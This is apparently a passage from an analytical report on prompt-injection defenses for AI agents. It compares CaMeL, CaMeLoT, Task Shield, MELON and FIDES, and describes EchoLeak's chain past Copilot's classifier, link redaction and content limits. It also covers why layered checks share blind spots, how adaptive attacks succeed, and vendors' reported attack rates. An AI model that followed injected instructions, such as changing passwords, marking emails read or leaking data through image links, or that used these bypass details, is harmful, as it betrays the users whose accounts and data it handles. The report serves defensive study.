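In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. In the test, the agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the hidden description. The policy allowed the change because amounts counted as trusted. But anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so in a real bank a stranger might be able to trigger the change without writing any instruction.

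CaMeLoT, a 2026 extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of every order in which the steps could happen, and a program called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. A rule might forbid disconnecting a computer from the company's network without approval, for example. CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so a long investigation might fail at its last step. CaMeLoT can find the missing approval at the start and send the plan back to the privileged model for repair.

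The search uses no language model, but it can block safe plans. One of CaMeLoT's rules forbids direct messages to a recipient taken from an untrusted source. This rule would block a plan that looks up Bob's address in a Slack channel and then writes to him, even though a user who does not know the address needs that plan.

### An action close to the task

The password change is an easy case because a question about spending gives no reason to change a password. In the Gray Swan scenario mentioned earlier, a user asks which emails are urgent, and the injected text makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. An assistant might have good reasons to mark an email as read. The table shows what each design implies for this case, which none of the papers tested.

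| Approach | What the decision depends on | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Whether the call contributes to the request | Marking an email as read can seem like part of sorting the inbox, and any score above zero passes |
| MELON | Whether the emails alone lead to a similar call | A match would reveal the attack, but a legitimate call to mark a different email as read might also match |
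| Chrome critic | The request and metadata about the call | Without the text of the email, the critic may not know that it concerns a deadline |
| CaMeL and FIDES | The labels and the policy for this tool | If the policy treats the call as consequential, it also blocks legitimate sorting based on what the emails say |

MELON looks best suited to this case because it tests where the call came from rather than whether it seems reasonable. Its weakness is the threshold for treating two calls as similar. Zhu and colleagues warn that with a low threshold, MELON can confuse a payment to an attacker with a payment to a friend. Two calls that mark different emails as read are at least as similar as those two payments.

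With FIDES, the quarantined model could instead read one email at a time and answer yes or no to whether it is urgent. The attacker's email could then corrupt only the answer about itself, not the one about the contract message. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy could accept such answers even for consequential actions, since a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. They left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests.

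Dziemian and colleagues did not vary how closely the harmful action resembled the agent's task, so their results do not show how quickly a check would become less accurate as the resemblance increased.

The judgment is hardest when the user asks the model to follow instructions in the source. Jia and colleagues give the example of the request "Complete my to-do list tasks." If the list includes paying an electricity bill, the payment serves the request only because it is on the list. An item that an attacker added would have the same justification.

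Task Shield's definition of a useful action lets such a list set the agent's tasks, so an item added by an attacker can count as one of them. MELON stopped the agent in nine cases of this kind, and FIDES blocks many of them in banking. The user could resolve the ambiguity by confirming the items before the agent starts, but that would add another approval prompt.

### When only the text is false

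An action check has nothing to block when an injection only falsifies a summary. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed. Of these, 48 used the text of the response, for instance to persuade the user to buy something expensive. In the other 18, the agent reused information it already had, made up the information, or called a tool that did not exist.

MELON performed worse when it compared the text of the responses as well as the tool calls. The success rate of the strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs could make the same malicious call but word their responses differently.

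FIDES has the same limit. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent recommend a particular place to the traveler, and Costa and colleagues exclude it from their count of real injections because it doesn't change any tool calls or leak private data. They note that a stricter policy could allow only text from trusted sources. But an assistant could hardly summarize a stranger's email under that policy.

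A tool call that matches the request can also contain text that an injection has altered. If a user asks an agent protected by FIDES to send a colleague a summary of three emails, an injection in one of the emails could make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and the agent would still send it. MELON would miss this too, because it does not compare the body of an email.

### Showing the user what the agent did

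Software could also put a list of actions next to the answer. For the bank customer, if nothing had blocked the password change, it might read:

- Read your transactions for March
- Changed your password

She would know she never asked for the second. The software would build each line from the logged call with a fixed template, so the model could not omit an action or misdescribe it.

The list would need to distinguish actions that happened from those that a check blocked. In one of its attack tests, AgentDojo's software counted a call as a success even though the policy had stopped it. Actions that change something should come before those that only read, or a reader could miss them among dozens of searches. The list should also show words taken from a source, such as an email's subject line, as quotations, because an attacker may have written them.

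Chrome has a similar feature, a work log that shows each step while the agent works, and the user can pause or stop the task at any time. Parker does not say whether software or a model writes the log's text, and reports no test of whether users notice an unwanted step.

Dziemian and colleagues expect people to struggle to find an attack in a record of tool calls because such records are long and complex, but their competition did not test this. The trace studies described earlier support that concern, though none of them included an injected action. A direct test would give two groups of people the same hijacked and normal runs. One group would see only the answers, and the other would also see a list built from the log. The test would then compare how many attacks each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

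If a summary were false, the list would show only that the agent had read an email. Costa and colleagues suggest marking text from untrusted sources when the program displays it. The mark would give the employee a reason to check the invoice amount, but it would also appear on every accurate summary of an outside email.

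## Do several checks together catch what each one misses?

A company could combine these checks by screening the supplier's email before the model reads it, removing outside links from the draft, and comparing each tool call with the employee's request. An attack would then have to get past every check that applies to it. Combining the checks helps less if they tend to miss the same attacks.

### EchoLeak

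In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found an attack that got past three layers of protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that started with an email to an employee from outside the company. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software could retrieve that email as background. The injected text then made the model leak private data through an image address in its answer, as in the Writer.com demonstration.

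The attack met Copilot's layers in this order:

| Layer | Where it worked | What it was there to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | On the email, before the model read it | Injected text entering the context |
| Link redaction | On the answer, before the user saw it | Links to outside addresses, which can carry data away |
| Limit on content sources | In the program that displayed the answer | Images and other content loading from domains outside an approved list |

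EchoLeak got past all three checks in one attack chain. The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken link or image in the answer, which did not mention the email behind the leak.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. The case therefore shows that the three layers could fail together, but not how often an ordinary attack would have passed them.

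Only the input classifier checked for the injection itself. After it missed the injection, the other two layers could only block one way for the data to leave, and neither would have caught a false amount in a summary.

The researchers could also work on the layers one at a time. In Reddy and Gujral's timeline, they first got past the classifier and the link redaction, then worked on the limit on content sources. An attacker who can try a product on their own account can probably do the same, because each attempt shows which layer stopped it.

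Reddy and Gujral recommend better filters and a stricter separation between outside email and internal documents. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. Such a limit does not depend on recognizing an attack, but Copilot might ignore a supplier's email that the employee needs. Reddy and Gujral analyzed the published attack and did not test their recommendations.

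### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks, and that a miss by one says nothing about whether the others will miss too. The share that gets past all three is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks are of a kind that none of the three can detect. If s is the size of this shared blind spot, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the rates at which the checks miss the remaining attacks, then

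share missed by all three = s + (1 − s) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃.

Each check still misses 10% overall if it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. All three checks together then miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01% of attacks. Out of 10,000 attacks, about 501 get through instead of 10, even though each check performs the same as before when tested alone.

A fourth check with the same blind spot would leave the share of attacks missed at about 5%. One that catches half of the attacks in the blind spot would reduce it to about 2.5%, even if it were mediocre at catching other attacks. A company gains more from a check that uses different evidence than from another version of one it already has.

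Combined checks sometimes miss the same injections. For example, the five text detectors that Liu and colleagues combined all missed nearly every injected text that had no explicit instruction. Checks at different stages can also all miss the same injection. A false amount in the visible text of a supplier's email could pass an input classifier, a grounding check and an action check, and only a comparison with the company's own records might reveal it.

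False alarms accumulate too. If each of three checks wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and any alarm is enough to block a message, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. In the earlier example of a million messages, that means about 29,700 blocked by mistake instead of about 10,000. The company could require several checks to agree, but it would then miss more attacks. With independent errors, the choice looks like this:

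| When the software blocks a message | Attacks missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check, used alone, raises an alarm | 10% | 1% |
| Any of the three raises an alarm | 0.1% | 3% |
| At least two of the three raise an alarm | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three raise an alarm | 27% | 0.0001% |

False alarms become more likely as tasks get longer. If its errors were independent, an action check that wrongly stops 1% of harmless calls would interrupt about 63% of runs with 100 harmless calls.

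### Attackers who adapt

These calculations treat attacks as random draws from a fixed collection. A real attacker can look for a blind spot and use only attacks that fall into it. Whether one exists then matters much more than the average miss rate.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers for the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

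A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks therefore shows that a defense stops those attacks. An attacker who studies the defense will probably succeed more often. The same is true of the low rates for Task Shield and MELON, which were measured with a handful of attacks on one benchmark.

The 90% figure comes from tests in which Nasr and colleagues gave attackers ample computing power. They tested defenses against jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, and they tested each defense by itself. Their results therefore do not predict how well a mass-mailed phishing email would work, or how much harder it is to beat several defenses together than one.

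### Developers' figures for browser agents

Anthropic reports results for its models with and without the safeguards it adds around them. All the rates in the table are the company's own. The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic's post on its Chrome extension. The news site VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's February 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. In May, VentureBeat took the Opus 4.8 figures from that model's system card.

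| Model | Test conditions | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser; adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning on; rate by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, reasoning on; rate per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the models. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5, so its higher rate without safeguards probably reflects a harder test. Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% in the later test, compared with 13.8% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, in the earlier one.

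Adding a layer does not always help much. Anthropic's first set of safeguards for the Chrome extension reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic says that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

Against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, that chance would reach 98% after only 20, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate by about a quarter. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so a success rate from one kind of work is weak evidence about another.

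Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb for zero results, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and possibly more if the attacker has better methods.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, states that the model did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test, but that in some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions only the improvement. Anthropic also introduced a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts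 costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, and most of its weakness there was in operating graphical interfaces. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) notes that most of these tests left out production safeguards, though Anthropic reported the adaptive tests both with and without its injection probes.

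### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has trained a model to attack its other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this attacker and several defending models trained against each other. The attacker could try a text on a defender, see the result and revise the text. In scenarios from the earlier Gray Swan competition, it found more working attacks than the human participants had. Adaptive attacks may therefore soon require much less skilled labor than they did in 2025.

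OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and tested the result in several ways, without the safeguards that surround the model in its products:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written attacks from the Gray Swan competition, replayed | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the same kind of scenario | Under 4% |
| Attacks, tasks and fields of work held out of training | Between 11% and just under 50% |

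The replayed attacks are a fixed set, and the corrected results, after researchers fixed one grading error, show that the model resisted all of them. The highest rates come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. One used the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks after the model had trained only on the weaker half. The first row alone would give a much better impression of the model than the last row alone.

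Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. On a Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside company designed the benchmark, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and its own model came first.

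The 20.0% is consistent with OpenAI's figure of under 4%, which is an average over attempts. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 20% of the time, so the number of attempts can matter as much as the model.

OpenAI published less in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. The card's only section on prompt injection covered known attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email.

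In the accounts discussed here, Microsoft and Google describe their layers but give no comparable rates. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's layers as hardened system prompts, markers around untrusted text, a detection service called Prompt Shields, and FIDES. For Google, it mentions automated systems that detect and respond to threats. Without comparable rates, a customer cannot compare these defenses with Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though the missing rates are not evidence that the defenses are weak.

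### A reported rate of zero

In August 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny published results for Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automated review. The product combined a model trained to resist injections, probes on incoming material and a classifier that judges the agent's intent. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested 72 scenarios ten times each for Anthropic and recorded a 0.00% attack success rate with Opus 5.

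wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that an attack aimed at this product succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

Both results can be correct. The 720 runs cover only 72 different situations, so by the same rule of thumb the true rate could be about 4% even for similar attacks. The blogger needed only one attack that worked, and its success rate can't be used to estimate how often other attacks would get through. The zero covers only the attacks the testers tried, and an attacker can use a different one.

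wunderwuzzi advises users to run the agent in an isolated environment and monitor what it does, whether or not auto mode is on. Isolation limits the damage without having to detect anything. A coding agent on a separate machine that holds no invoices cannot send one to a stranger, even if an injection passes every check. The employee's assistant is harder to isolate, because it needs the supplier's email and the company's records to do its job.
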